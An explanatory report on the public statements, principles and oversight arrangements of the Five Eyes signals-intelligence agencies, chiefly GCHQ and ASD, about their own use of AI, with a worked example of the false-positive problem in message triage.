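# What the Five Eyes intelligence agencies say publicly about their own use of AI

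## The agencies, the work they give to AI and the kinds of statement they make

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under the UKUSA Agreement. Each country has an agency for signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Since 2020 these agencies and their governments have published principles, papers and strategies on how they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work, and their leaders have described that use in speeches. Nearly all of the work is secret, so most of what the public can learn about it comes from these statements.

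Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) gathers foreign signals intelligence and works against cyber attacks through its National Cyber Security Centre, according to a UK government guide of October 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, does both jobs for the United States, according to its *Mission & Combat Support* page. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does both and also conducts offensive cyber operations, as its *Who we are* page states. Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) has five tasks set by law, listed on its *Mandate* page, including foreign intelligence and cyber security. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) leads on interception and cyber security, but says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat and draws on its partners' intelligence and technology.

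### Two jobs, two uses of AI

All five agencies intercept foreign communications and practise cyber defence, which means detecting, blocking and recovering from attacks on computers and networks. AI helps with these two jobs for different reasons.

The difficulty in interception is volume. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study that GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, draws on a 2016 official review to explain how GCHQ then carried out bulk interception. GCHQ first chose which communications links to tap, judging by the likely value of their traffic. Filters then discarded the traffic least likely to matter. Analysts ran queries on the rest, some about a single target and some combining several criteria, and used their own judgement to pick which results to read. The Investigatory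 Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the British agencies, has said it is confident that people never look at most of what comes in. Triage means using software to sort a mass of data so that analysts first see the items most likely to matter, and it is an obvious use for machine learning.

Cyber defenders often have little time to respond to an attack. Older antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats. A learning system can instead model normal activity on a network and react when something departs from it. Babuta and colleagues wrote that modern threats require a response far faster than human decision-making allows. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), which is part of CSE, warned that the newest AI models had in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. Requiring a person to decide first is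 much riskier in cyber defence than in message filtering, because a flagged message can usually wait for an analyst, while an intruder may copy files and leave before anyone opens the alert.

### A worked example of triage

The following numbers are invented and do not describe any agency's system. Suppose 10 million messages arrive, of which 100 matter. A classifier, software that sorts items into categories, correctly labels 99% of the messages that matter and 99% of those that do not.

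| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Messages that do not | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| All messages | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier finds 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the nearly 10 million irrelevant messages, or about 100,000, so roughly one flagged message in 1,000 matters. The classifier would have to leave about 99.999% of the irrelevant messages unflagged for half of the flagged messages to matter.

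The agency might also promise that a human reviews every flag. At one minute each, this would take about 1,670 hours, a full working day for about 209 analysts. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be correct 99.9% of the time but would miss everything the system was built to find. The agency could therefore keep its promise even if the review were a formality. The promise also doesn't cover the message the classifier missed, or the 9.9 million others that software examined and set aside. To judge such a promise, an outsider would need to know how many flags each reviewer handles and how often reviewers disagree with the machine. Real systems apply several filters in turn, which improves the ratio at each step but usually loses a few more of the 100.

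The same table also supports the case for triage. With the classifier, analysts looking for those 100 messages read about one in a hundred of the 10 million, instead of having to read them all or leave most unexamined.

### Necessity, proportionality and the overseers

Whether that counts as a gain for privacy is a legal question of necessity and proportionality. An intrusion is necessary if the agency needs it for a lawful purpose, and proportionate if it is no greater than its aim justifies. In *Bank Mellat* (2013), the UK Supreme Court divided proportionality into four requirements. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must be rationally connected to that aim. A less intrusive measure must not have been sufficient, and the outcome must strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

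AI makes the tests of necessity and proportionality harder to apply because it can change what an agency can learn from data long after the agency has collected it. Babuta and colleagues observed that the British authorisation process concentrates on collection, and concluded that agencies must repeat both tests whenever they apply a new technique to data they already hold. GCHQ does require its analysts to write down why a search is necessary and proportionate when they query bulk data it has collected, and IPCO's inspectors found these justifications adequate.

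It is still disputed whether automated processing intrudes on privacy before a person examines the data. In a 2019 case that the campaign group Liberty brought against the British government, both sides accepted that privacy is engaged from the moment of collection. The government argued that no "meaningful" intrusion happens until someone selects data for examination, a position Liberty called "dangerous and artificial". The European Court of Human Rights has tended to treat storage and automatic filtering as interference in themselves. Babuta and colleagues did not settle the question, but they warned against assuming that automated processing is less intrusive, since it may lead to the examination of material that nobody would otherwise have had the capacity to process. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* (2025) similarly said that investigations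 could take in far more people than before. Janjeva and Oswald, two of Babuta's RUSI co-authors, later worked with the computer scientist Muffy Calder on a framework for assessing intrusion across the whole life of an automated system (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023).

Several types of oversight body apply these tests from outside the agencies. FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*, the summary of a London meeting in October 2025, illustrates the range. Some bodies act before an operation. In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the use of the most intrusive powers, an arrangement called the "double lock". Inspectors-general in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and a review agency in Canada, mostly examine conduct afterwards. Britain also has a tribunal for people who believe a public authority has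 unlawfully used covert techniques against them. Parliamentary committees tend to oversee the agencies less closely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD's purpose* page, for example, lists its committee's remit as administration, spending and legislation, plus whatever parliament or a minister refers to it.

AI was on the agenda in London, where IPCO described a "Scope of Interest", a basis for gathering information on how the authorities it oversees use AI. Australia's inspector-general described an inquiry into the same subject. More than five years after the first public principles, some overseers were still finding out how the bodies they oversee use AI.

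### The RUSI study of 2020

The study that GCHQ commissioned, published in April 2020, already contains much of the vocabulary of later British statements. Babuta and colleagues reviewed the published literature and held confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the intelligence agencies, police, companies, universities, the law and civil society. They omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with project partners, and stated that this did not influence their findings. Readers cannot trace many of the claims to a source. The study describes most uses of AI as things agencies "could" do, and is better evidence of what practitioners thought AI could do for them than of what GCHQ was using at the time.

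It sorted those uses into office work, cyber security and intelligence analysis. Office work, described in the study as the most likely to bring benefits soon, covered personnel, logistics and accounts, as well as checks on the agencies' own compliance, such as searching database logs for improper use. Intelligence analysis included transcribing and translating intercepted speech, identifying speakers, matching faces, summarising video, shielding analysts from violent or abusive images, and triaging bulk data. Parts of the study are now out of date. Its example of rapid progress in language software was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could write coherent paragraphs, and it doesn't cover the software agents that the agencies now write about.

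Analysis also included "behavioural analytics", which applies algorithms to data about individuals to forecast what they will do. The authors were doubtful about it, although officials were interested. After the terrorist attacks of 2017 in London and Manchester, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the police had sought better ways to detect worrying activity in data, and an official reviewer concluded in 2019 that behavioural analytics was "here to stay". Research since the 1950s had also shown that statistical forecasts were usually more accurate than unstructured human judgement.

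Babuta and colleagues replied that a good average score can mislead about any one person, and that terrorism is particularly hard to predict. Attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and attackers' backgrounds and motives vary so widely that no consistent profile exists. They also cited a mass collaboration in which researchers applied machine learning to rich data on people's lives and predicted outcomes only slightly better than a simple benchmark did. They concluded that predicting individual behaviour was "neither feasible nor desirable". The triage example supports this, because a given error rate wrongly flags more innocent people when the thing sought is rarer.

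The study instead recommended augmented intelligence, its term for AI that collects information from several sources and flags significant items while a person makes the judgement. It quoted backers with interests of their own: staff of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, and the head of London's Metropolitan Police, who thought the public more likely to accept technology described in those terms. The study also warned that users may come to defer to the software, which would make the decision automated in practice. To prevent this, it recommended designing systems so that people without technical training can understand the margins of error, and treating an AI result as one more source to weigh.

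The argument for augmented intelligence concerned analysis. The same study found that none of the uses it identified could replace human judgement, yet it also described cyber defences that respond in real time, and it did not reconcile the two. The promise that a person decides suits the agencies' analysis much better than their cyber defence.

The study listed 19 existing sets of AI guidance and principles and found them insufficient, because it was unclear how to apply them in this field or who should check that they were followed. Academic lawyers disagreed, for instance, about whether keeping a trained model amounts to keeping the personal data used to train it, which matters to an agency with legal limits on retaining data. The study called for guidance specific to national security, within the existing oversight system, and warned that too many layers of oversight could stifle innovation.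 It also said overseers should have enough technical expertise, and noted that IPCO had reprimanded MI5 in 2019 for handling data unlawfully.

### What kind of promise, and to whom

The commitments that followed differ in force. Law binds an agency until the legislature changes it. Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), for example, sets out CSE's double role in law. Internal policy binds staff, but the agency writes it and can change it, and outsiders may learn of it only through an overseer's report. Anyone can quote published principles, such as the American ones of 2020 and those in GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics, back at the agency, but the principles do not by themselves give anyone grounds for a court case. An official's remark has even less weight. In 2020 the outgoing head of MI5 told the *Financial Times* that he was interested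 in AI for making sense of thousands of people's "data lives" in close to real time, but this did not commit the service to anything.

Documents from overseers need to be sorted in the same way. In spring 2025 IPCO published its Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions for judging whether an AI model is proportionate at each stage from concept to use. The framework builds on the 2023 research. IPCO (2025) said it does not replace the legal test. The panel's advice also does not represent IPCO's policy.

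The cyber defence arms of these agencies also publish a great deal about other people's use of AI, as distinct from their own. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint call to action, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, would transform attack and defence within months, and urged business leaders to patch faster, retire old systems and use AI in their own defences. The statement does not describe how the signatories use AI themselves.

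On 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published guidance that is more detailed and easier to mistake for a description of its own practice. ASD advises security chiefs to require human approval for high-impact actions and to let AI act alone only where the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Within those limits it accepts automated responses "at machine speed", which is a more workable answer to the problem of time than the RUSI study offered. It also lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks, which is to be expected in a reviewer who faces 1,000 false alarms for each real one. This advice is for others and doesn't show that ASD follows the same rules.

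Some releases combine advice with statements about an agency's own use of AI. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, which announced the joint statement in New Zealand, is one example. In it, Catriona Robinson, the GCSB's cyber security chief, gave advice and also said that her centre "is accessing frontier AI models" to understand the risks and inform its guidance. She did not name the models.

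## Britain: GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI and what followed

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* came out on 25 February 2021, ten months after the RUSI study the agency had commissioned. Much of the paper is background for the general public, including the history of the Bletchley Park codebreakers and an explanation of how a neural network learns. The rest describes what GCHQ hoped to do with AI and the rules it meant to follow.

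GCHQ gave examples of how AI could help counter four threats. Software could learn the patterns of activity that malicious programs leave on networks and add them to a "dictionary", so that defenders recognise later cyber attacks sooner. It could search messages and chat rooms for signs of grooming to protect children online. It could follow long chains of online payments to reveal who belongs to criminal groups that traffic drugs, weapons and people. It could also detect and block networks of machine-run social media accounts that spread disinformation from foreign states.

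GCHQ wrote that AI "could" do most of these tasks. Jeremy Fleming, then its director, was more definite at the launch, calling AI "already invaluable in many of our missions", according to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ sets out rules of the road for AI in cyber*. GCHQ was therefore using AI by 2021, but the public could not tell for which tasks. GCHQ was also selective in its examples. It listed five areas of work in the paper, including counter-terrorism and support for military operations, but gave no example specific to either of those two. Few readers would oppose the four examples it chose, and they learn little from them about how GCHQ might use AI on bulk interception, which is far more disputed.

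### Fairness, empowerment and transparency

GCHQ discussed the ethical risks under four headings: fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and privacy. It drew on a 2019 guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

A system can be unfair in its data, its design or its outcomes. Skewed training data has produced speech and face recognition that works well for white men and badly for other people. A design can be unfair because developers choose which facts to feed into a model, and may include ethnicity or social class based on their own assumptions. An outcome can be unfair if the system has an unreasonable effect on a particular group, for example because its developers gave it an unacceptable goal. GCHQ promised to be able to show that it had taken steps to minimise bias and had checked its models' outputs for discrimination. It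 did not say who would see this evidence, or how large a disparity would stop it from using a system.

GCHQ used "empowerment" to mean that AI should give people better information and more options, without taking decisions away from them or hiding the software's part in those decisions. Its main commitment on empowerment was to teach all its staff, including senior leaders, about AI ethics and how AI works.

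GCHQ admitted that transparency is difficult with deep-learning systems, which are often the most powerful available, because people cannot always work out which factors a system took into account. It therefore promised tests to demonstrate that a method is valid and reliable, and said it would use techniques for explaining models "where appropriate". It also repeated the RUSI study's advice to give readable margins of error and to treat an AI result as only part of the evidence. GCHQ said it would record a plan for each system's whole life, because performance declines as the world changes. For example, a program that was good at detecting malware several years ago will miss much of today's malware unless someone updates it.

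These measures mostly serve GCHQ's own analysts and developers. GCHQ made the public a general promise to explain how and why it uses AI "while protecting our genuine secrets".

### Who decides

GCHQ's central rule is that AI informs analysts but does not make decisions about individuals. The agency expected software to sort data, suggest patterns and learn to identify "valuable behavioural indicators". A person would then review what the software flagged, as in the augmented intelligence model that RUSI's researchers had recommended, and no action would follow automatically. GCHQ treated cyber defence differently, writing that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person to confirm its decision before it put up any protection.

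The exception is wider than it first appears, because GCHQ stated that many of the areas where it most needs AI have to operate at machine speed. It gave cyber defence as an example but did not name the others. It also did not set conditions for letting software act alone, such as requiring that a person be able to reverse the action afterwards. Blocking networks of fake accounts, one of GCHQ's proposed uses, is a hard case because the software acts against machines but would silence a person if it mistook a real user for a machine.

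The rule about individuals rests partly on a judgement about the software of the time. GCHQ wrote that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions" and that existing systems could handle only narrow, tightly defined problems with human support. That description is out of date, because the general-purpose models of 2026 can summarise large collections of documents, write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. For many tasks, lack of sophistication would now be a weak reason on its own for keeping a person in charge.

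Other reasons have lasted better. The RUSI study objected to predicting terrorism because there are few past attacks to learn from, and a better model doesn't change that. A more capable model also isn't necessarily easier to explain, and GCHQ accepted that it must be able to explain decisions that affect people's privacy. The law reserves some decisions for people, as the double lock does for interception warrants. Public opinion is another reason, since only one person in ten supported national security agencies' use of predictive tools in a 2025 study reported by Computer Weekly.

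GCHQ wrote that it expected its approach to "resemble" augmented intelligence. This wording does not set a permanent rule, so GCHQ can change its approach when it thinks the software is good enough.

Better software can also weaken the rule that a person makes the decision, even when analysts follow it. If an analyst reads a model's summary of 500 messages instead of the messages themselves, the analyst still makes the decision, but bases it on what the summary includes. GCHQ's promise mainly covers who decides, not how far that person depends on the software.

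### Two assessments of each model

GCHQ's most specific commitment, on privacy, is to assess necessity and proportionality both when it considers using operational data to train or test a model and when it applies the model to an operational dataset. If GCHQ wanted to build the grooming detector with messages it had intercepted, staff would have to justify training the software on those messages, then separately justify running the finished detector on another collection.

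It makes sense to separate the assessments because the people whose messages train the detector may have no connection with any later investigation. But GCHQ's definition of necessity fits the training stage poorly. An analyst must show that the activity meets a valid intelligence requirement and that there is no reasonable prospect of obtaining the wanted information by other means. Developers training a model are trying to build a better tool and are not yet seeking information about anyone in particular. Almost any additional data might improve the tool, so the test does little to help them decide when to stop adding data.

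The assessment framework that IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel published in April 2025 deals with training more directly. The panel asks developers to justify the volume of data they use and consider whether they could use less. It also asks whether greater intrusion during training could reduce intrusion when the model is in use. A detector trained on more messages might flag fewer innocent people, but an agency could use the same reasoning to defend ever larger training sets. The framework also covers whether data could leak to an outside supplier and whether results arrive too fast for people to inspect. The panel says that there are no correct or incorrect answers, so no answer requires an agency to stop.

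In the summary of its paper, GCHQ states that IPCO can audit both assessments. In the main text, it promises regular audit only of statements about operational activities governed by the Investigatory Powers Act. The Act, passed in 2016, sets out the agencies' intrusive powers, the purposes for which they may use them and the approval they need. GCHQ praised it as "technology neutral", meaning that its principles stay fixed while the agencies' methods change, so a new technique does not require a new law. This neutrality is less reassuring given the RUSI study's point that British authorisation concentrates on collection.

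### The human rights objection

Critics writing for about:intel, an online forum on surveillance and democracy, welcomed GCHQ's openness but objected that the agency had put ethics ahead of human rights law. They pointed to its description of fairness as something everyone recognises when they experience it but would struggle to define. Two developers could apply that description in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

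The critics argued that human rights law supplies a procedure. An agency identifies which rights a tool affects, which may include the right to life as well as privacy, and then determines whether the interference is lawful. Over decades, courts have worked out what those rights mean, and people whose rights the state violates can seek a remedy. The critics wanted GCHQ to follow this procedure, through a human rights impact assessment, before it deployed a tool. They conceded that this is difficult because courts have developed the law mainly by judging conduct after the event.

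GCHQ's paper had partly answered this by saying that ethics adds to the law and doesn't replace it. The agency named the Human Rights Act and the Data Protection Act among the laws that bind it. It also quoted a speech in which Fleming said that an action must be right as well as legal. Even so, GCHQ discussed bias mainly as an ethical matter, and the assessments it requires concern intrusion into privacy. A tool could pass both assessments and still discriminate by wrongly flagging one ethnic group more often than others.

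The critics also suspected GCHQ of reading the necessity test too narrowly. Human rights law requires a measure to be "necessary in a democratic society", while GCHQ's analysts ask whether they could reasonably get the information another way. The critics argued that an AI tool might be the only way to find something out and still be one that a democracy should not use.

GCHQ has a reasonable reply to this criticism. Elsewhere in the paper, it explains that the case for an interception warrant must outweigh the effect on privacy "or other rights", so the balancing that the critics found missing under necessity takes place under proportionality. But that passage is about warrants. In the section on AI, GCHQ defines proportionality as a balance between intrusiveness and value, and leaves out other rights.

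### Promises and later statements

GCHQ announced four next steps. It would write an ethical code of practice for its software developers, with guidance on how to meet the standards. It would train staff at all levels in the issues AI raises. It would recruit from a wider range of people, where it admitted it had "much to do". It would review its internal governance to cover the whole life of an AI system and include a way to escalate novel or difficult cases. The agency already had an ethics counsellor, a senior civil servant who has advised staff and kept the board informed since 2014.

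None of the four steps had a deadline. GCHQ described the code as internal policy and did not promise to publish it. Outsiders therefore depend on other evidence of what changed, such as remarks by agency heads, new legislation and overseers' reports.

In 2024 the then heads of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, described their use of AI in a joint statement. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, reproduces part of it. The two heads wrote that they were using AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information "in a sea of data". They also said they were training it to test their own operations for weaknesses, so that they could stay secret when necessary.

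The joint CIA and MI6 statement is in the present tense, whereas GCHQ had mostly written "could". Using AI for "ideation", or coming up with ideas, also goes beyond flagging items for review, since the software may help decide what an analyst looks into. But the statement doesn't separate the two agencies' uses of AI, so readers can't tell which does what, and GCHQ did not sign it.

### A lighter regime for some bulk data

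In 2023 GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 were lobbying for looser legal safeguards on bulk personal datasets because they felt the existing safeguards restricted their ability to train AI models, according to Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, which cited *The Guardian*. These datasets contain information about many people, most of whom are not of intelligence interest and are unlikely to become so.

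The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, which became law in April 2024, created a lighter regime for bulk datasets whose subjects have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as a collection of published news articles. A "category authorisation" can cover many datasets with similar content. The change makes such data easier for the agencies to keep and examine. The new test concerns privacy, not AI, so the change does not show that the agencies now train models on this data.

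The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) records an argument over who should check the new regime. The committee, whose nine members see highly classified material, accepted the principle but doubted that it would always be clear how much privacy a person could expect. AI makes that judgement harder because software can link a news article, an old forum post and a property listing, all of them public, and reveal something the person never published.

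The government had planned an annual report to ministers on every dataset authorised under the regime. The committee asked it to send the same report to the committee and to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The government refused, but agreed to send the committee a separate report on new and renewed category authorisations, with no detail on datasets that the agencies had authorised individually. The committee did not understand the refusal, since its own proposal would have meant less work for the agencies.

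Parliamentary oversight was also weak in practice during this period. The committee did not exist between 30 May and 16 December 2024 because of the general election and the delay in appointing new members. It reported that gaps in its remit and problems with staffing and governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

### What IPCO began to ask

GCHQ said in 2021 that IPCO could audit its privacy assessments. IPCO did not formally define which uses of AI it was interested in until 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Its "Scope of Interest" covers AI that agencies use to prepare applications for intrusive powers, carry out authorised activity, analyse the resulting data, or manage its retention, sharing and deletion. The scope includes AI features in ordinary commercial software as well as specially built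 tools.

IPCO says on its *Policy Documents* page that it is mainly interested in whether AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate, and how AI changes the intrusion on their privacy. Both questions are relevant to triage, because triage could make each investigation less intrusive and still increase intrusion overall.

The definition now guides IPCO's inspections. The technology chapter of the 2024 report gives no findings about any particular agency's AI, but IPCO promises an update in the report for 2025. IPCO also stopped giving each organisation its own chapter to make the report shorter and easier to read, but this makes GCHQ's record harder to follow from year to year.

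IPCO has limited capacity for this work. It oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024. The Home Secretary gave it £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, although the 2024 Act had added the new dataset regime to its duties. IPCO warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections. Its Technology Advisory Panel has six members, and Computer Weekly has asked whether so small a group is equipped to oversee the intelligence agencies. IPCO notes that the panel's advice cannot constrain the judicial commissioners' decisions.

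### Exemptions and gaps in the law

Privacy International's report *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, released on 3 November 2026, covers how British agencies use AI and how the law regulates it. The group concluded that the agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, find key information, gauge sentiment and profile people. It acknowledged relying on limited public information and on assumptions based on other countries' practice and what the tools can do.

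Some of the British evidence in the companion article is indirect. It cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Amazon would host data for the intelligence agencies, and a further £330 million the government gave to a security technology fund in 2025. Hosting data makes it easier to run AI but does not show which models the agencies run, and the technologies the fund supports may not include AI. On social media monitoring, the article cites American reports about student visa holders. The capabilities of a profiling tool are a good reason to ask GCHQ whether it uses one, but they are not evidence that it does.

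Privacy International's legal criticisms are stronger, because anyone can check them against the statutes. It found that intelligence agencies can be exempt from some safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. GCHQ had cited several of these laws as reassurance, along with a UN expert's view in 2018 that British privacy controls were among the world's most sophisticated. GCHQ's voluntary commitments matter more wherever an exemption applies. For instance, if equality law did not fully cover a system, GCHQ's promise to minimise bias might be the main protection against discrimination, and a member of the public could not enforce it.

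GCHQ holds that a technology-neutral law can govern any technique, including AI, through general tests of necessity and proportionality. Privacy International argues that the Act is inadequate for AI. The 2024 amendment supports the group's case to some extent, since the agencies themselves had complained that existing rules on datasets were poorly suited to training models, although they wanted looser rules and the group wants tighter ones.

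Secrecy also makes it difficult to get a remedy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report on AI in general by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the British legal landscape "patchy and confused" and noted that people often do not know when AI affects them. In intelligence work they will hardly ever know. If a model wrongly flags someone, that person has little reason to suspect it and complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

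Privacy International wants the law to prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. A ban on automated decisions about individuals would make GCHQ's current policy a legal obligation, which would still apply if the agency came to believe the software was sophisticated enough to make those decisions.

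## Australia, Canada and New Zealand: one detailed framework, one strategy and a thinner record

Nearly two years after GCHQ's paper, the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) published its own, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Signals Directorate*. It describes AI, much as GCHQ's does, as software that learns to solve problems faster and on a larger scale than people could. The paper is short, and has less on ethical theory than GCHQ's and more on which committees and overseers apply the rules.

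ASD wrote that it "already leverages AI" in cyber security, intelligence analysis and support for the Australian Defence Force. But it described most of the tasks within these fields as things AI "can" or "will" do, so readers cannot tell which systems were running in January 2023.

In cyber security, the tasks include detecting incidents early, assessing damage, and suggesting and ranking responses. In intelligence analysis, software would filter large amounts of data to pick out "high interest communications". ASD was more open about this than GCHQ, whose examples avoided bulk interception. For the military, AI would combine information from several sources and analyse threat data fast enough to help protect ships, aircraft and other platforms.

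ASD gave no example of using AI in an offensive cyber operation, although such operations are one of its main jobs. It said the government was investing A$9.9 billion over ten years in REDSPICE, a programme to expand ASD's intelligence, cyber security and offensive capabilities, and that the programme included advanced AI.

### Five principles

| Principle | What ASD promises |
|---|---|
| Lawful and appropriate | To develop and use AI in line with the laws and policies that govern ASD and protect Australians' privacy |
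| Enabling human decision-making | To keep human assessment and judgement central |
| Reliable and secure | To make sure systems keep meeting their purpose and to protect them from interference |
| Accurate and fair | To "endeavour to remove unintended bias" |
| Accountable, transparent and explainable | To keep systems under human oversight and control, with clear accountability at every stage of development |

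ASD qualified the last principle by saying it would balance transparency against the need to protect "sensitive equities", meaning the secrets its work depends on. This is reasonable, because ASD's targets would change their behaviour if they knew its methods. But ASD itself decides what to withhold and outsiders cannot see what that is, so the promise of transparency is most useful to overseers with security clearances.

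ASD's privacy commitment is narrower than GCHQ's. It refers to the privacy of Australian citizens, but most of the people whose communications ASD seeks are foreigners. None of ASD's five principles requires anything like GCHQ's two assessments of necessity and proportionality, although ASD has said it wants to operate proportionately.

Much of the framework was also unfinished. ASD recognised that a model can become less accurate as the world changes, that staff may use it for a purpose it was not built for, and that an adversary may tamper with it. It promised guidelines on bias and standards for accuracy, reliability and monitoring, but set no dates for them.

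### Human involvement in "significant or difficult" decisions

ASD attributed two of its most specific commitments to the Comprehensive Review of the Legal Framework of the National Intelligence Community, a government-commissioned review of Australian intelligence law. ASD committed to send parliament's intelligence committee a submission every year on how it is developing AI for intelligence, and to keep humans involved in "significant or difficult" decisions based on AI. It described both as recommendations it had implemented and did not cite a law that requires them.

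GCHQ's rule on human involvement is about decisions on individuals. ASD's also covers significant decisions that do not single anyone out. It would apply, for example, if software proposed disconnecting a hospital's network during a cyber attack.

The rule is weaker in other ways. ASD did not define "significant" or "difficult", or say who decides whether a case qualifies. "Involvement" could also mean less than making the decision. ASD set more exact limits in its May 2026 guidance to other organisations.

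The rule has another weakness when software does triage. In the worked example earlier, the classifier set aside 9.9 million messages, including one that mattered. The rule would not have led a person to check that message, because no single decision to set a message aside looks significant or difficult when the software makes it. The missed message becomes significant only if someone later learns what was in it.

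### The framework's machinery

Inside ASD, the Data, Technology and Infrastructure Committee makes the senior decisions on data and technology. The Operational Compliance Committee helps make sure staff follow the law and internal policy, including the AI framework. Its work covers offensive cyber operations, so the AI principles should apply to those operations too.

The main external checks on ASD are the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) and the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS). The inspector-general examines whether ASD acts legally, properly and consistently with human rights, and can compel people to give evidence. The committee oversees administration, spending and legislation. That remit alone would not guarantee it a regular view of ASD's capabilities, but the yearly AI submission provides one.

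ASD also planned a searchable catalogue of AI tools and models it had shown to meet its principles. Staff could reuse the approved tools, and ASD thought the catalogue might make it easier to share AI with its Five Eyes partners. An inspector could use the catalogue as a list of what to examine, but would have to find tools staff had adopted without approval another way.

The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which the department posted in March 2026, covers Australia's two other defence intelligence agencies but leaves ASD under its own framework. ASD's own principles are especially important because, according to InnovationAus' *Govt AI use to go under the microscope*, the federal government's general AI policy also has carve-outs for Defence and security agencies.

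The Department of Defence's policy is more demanding than ASD's on accountability. It requires an identifiable official to be accountable for each AI system at every stage of its life, and staff must document each handover. ASD promised "clear accountabilities" without saying who would hold them. Defence also says its policy covers frontier models, which ASD's 2023 paper does not mention.

### What Australia's overseers have reported

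In January 2024 Christopher Jessup, then inspector-general, opened an inquiry into the use of AI by ASD and five other intelligence agencies. *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) reported no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. The agencies mainly used AI to help analysts make sense of large collections of unstructured data, and none used it for autonomous action or decisions. Some had set up AI ethics boards, and some used AI to monitor and audit other AI models. A few wanted to explore more autonomous systems.

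The inspector-general has examined the subject, but only lightly. The legal purpose of his inquiry was to establish whether he could and should inquire further. His office sent the agencies written questions and followed up where necessary, so the findings rest largely on the agencies' own answers. Because Jessup reported on the six agencies together, readers cannot tell whether ASD was among those with an ethics board or those interested in more autonomy. He also did not explain whether "autonomous action" would include software that blocks a cyber attack before anyone reviews it.

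Jessup made three recommendations. In two of them, he asked the agencies to keep improving how they govern AI and how well others can audit it, especially if they gave AI more autonomy. In the third, he asked them to keep working with policymakers so that new laws and frameworks "don't preclude" intelligence work. He reasoned that general AI principles often assume a service that deals openly with the public, and fit covert work poorly. For example, a duty to tell people when an algorithm has assessed them could alert a spy. Even so, it is unusual for an overseer to encourage agencies to help shape the rules he will hold them to.

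According to IGIS, secrecy usually prevents the inspector-general from publishing a full inquiry report, but this one was an exception. In a letter to a Senate committee, *Submission regarding the use of Artificial Intelligence by the Intelligence Community* (Jessup, 2024), he explained that he was first checking with the agencies that the draft contained nothing classified or operationally sensitive.

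Routine inspections offer less evidence about AI. IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 17 completed inspections of ASD and describes none of them as being about AI. Some descriptions are vague enough that they could include AI, such as one of a "program connected to its cyber security function". Inspectors found possible problems in only one inspection, which concerned how ASD assessed human rights risks when working with foreign partners.

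The same report shows more clearly how oversight handles ordinary mistakes. The inspector-general agreed with ASD that eight incidents had broken the law. In three of them, staff misunderstood exceptions in the interception law and made errors in carrying out the work. An earlier inspection by the inspector-general's office had found one of the three, and ASD's internal audits had found the other two. ASD said it would look into building automatic checks into its systems, which might prevent some breaches. The incidents also show the limits of a principle that AI must be lawful, since ASD's staff sometimes misread the law even when using long-established powers.

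Parliament's committee chose AI as one of the subjects of its review for 2022–23 and presented its report in February 2025, 19 months after that year ended. PJCIS (2025) said the agencies' "detailed and useful information" had reassured it that they were planning carefully for the technology. The public cannot check this, because the hearings and most of the submissions were classified. Parliament of Australia's *Committee Activities During the Review Period* names three bodies that provided unclassified versions, and ASD is not one of them. The committee's statement is consistent with ASD having sent its yearly AI submission but does not confirm it.

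The inspector-general's office had 49 ongoing employees in June 2025. A year later its remit grew to ten agencies, adding, among others, the intelligence work of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs. IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) notes that the agencies' use of AI is increasing. The office, led by Michael Barnes since April 2026, has a seconded technical adviser and prioritises inspecting new capabilities, which should include AI systems. Some agencies already use AI to audit the systems that the office inspects. The office does not use AI in its own core oversight work, though it has begun limited tests for corporate, policy and legal tasks.

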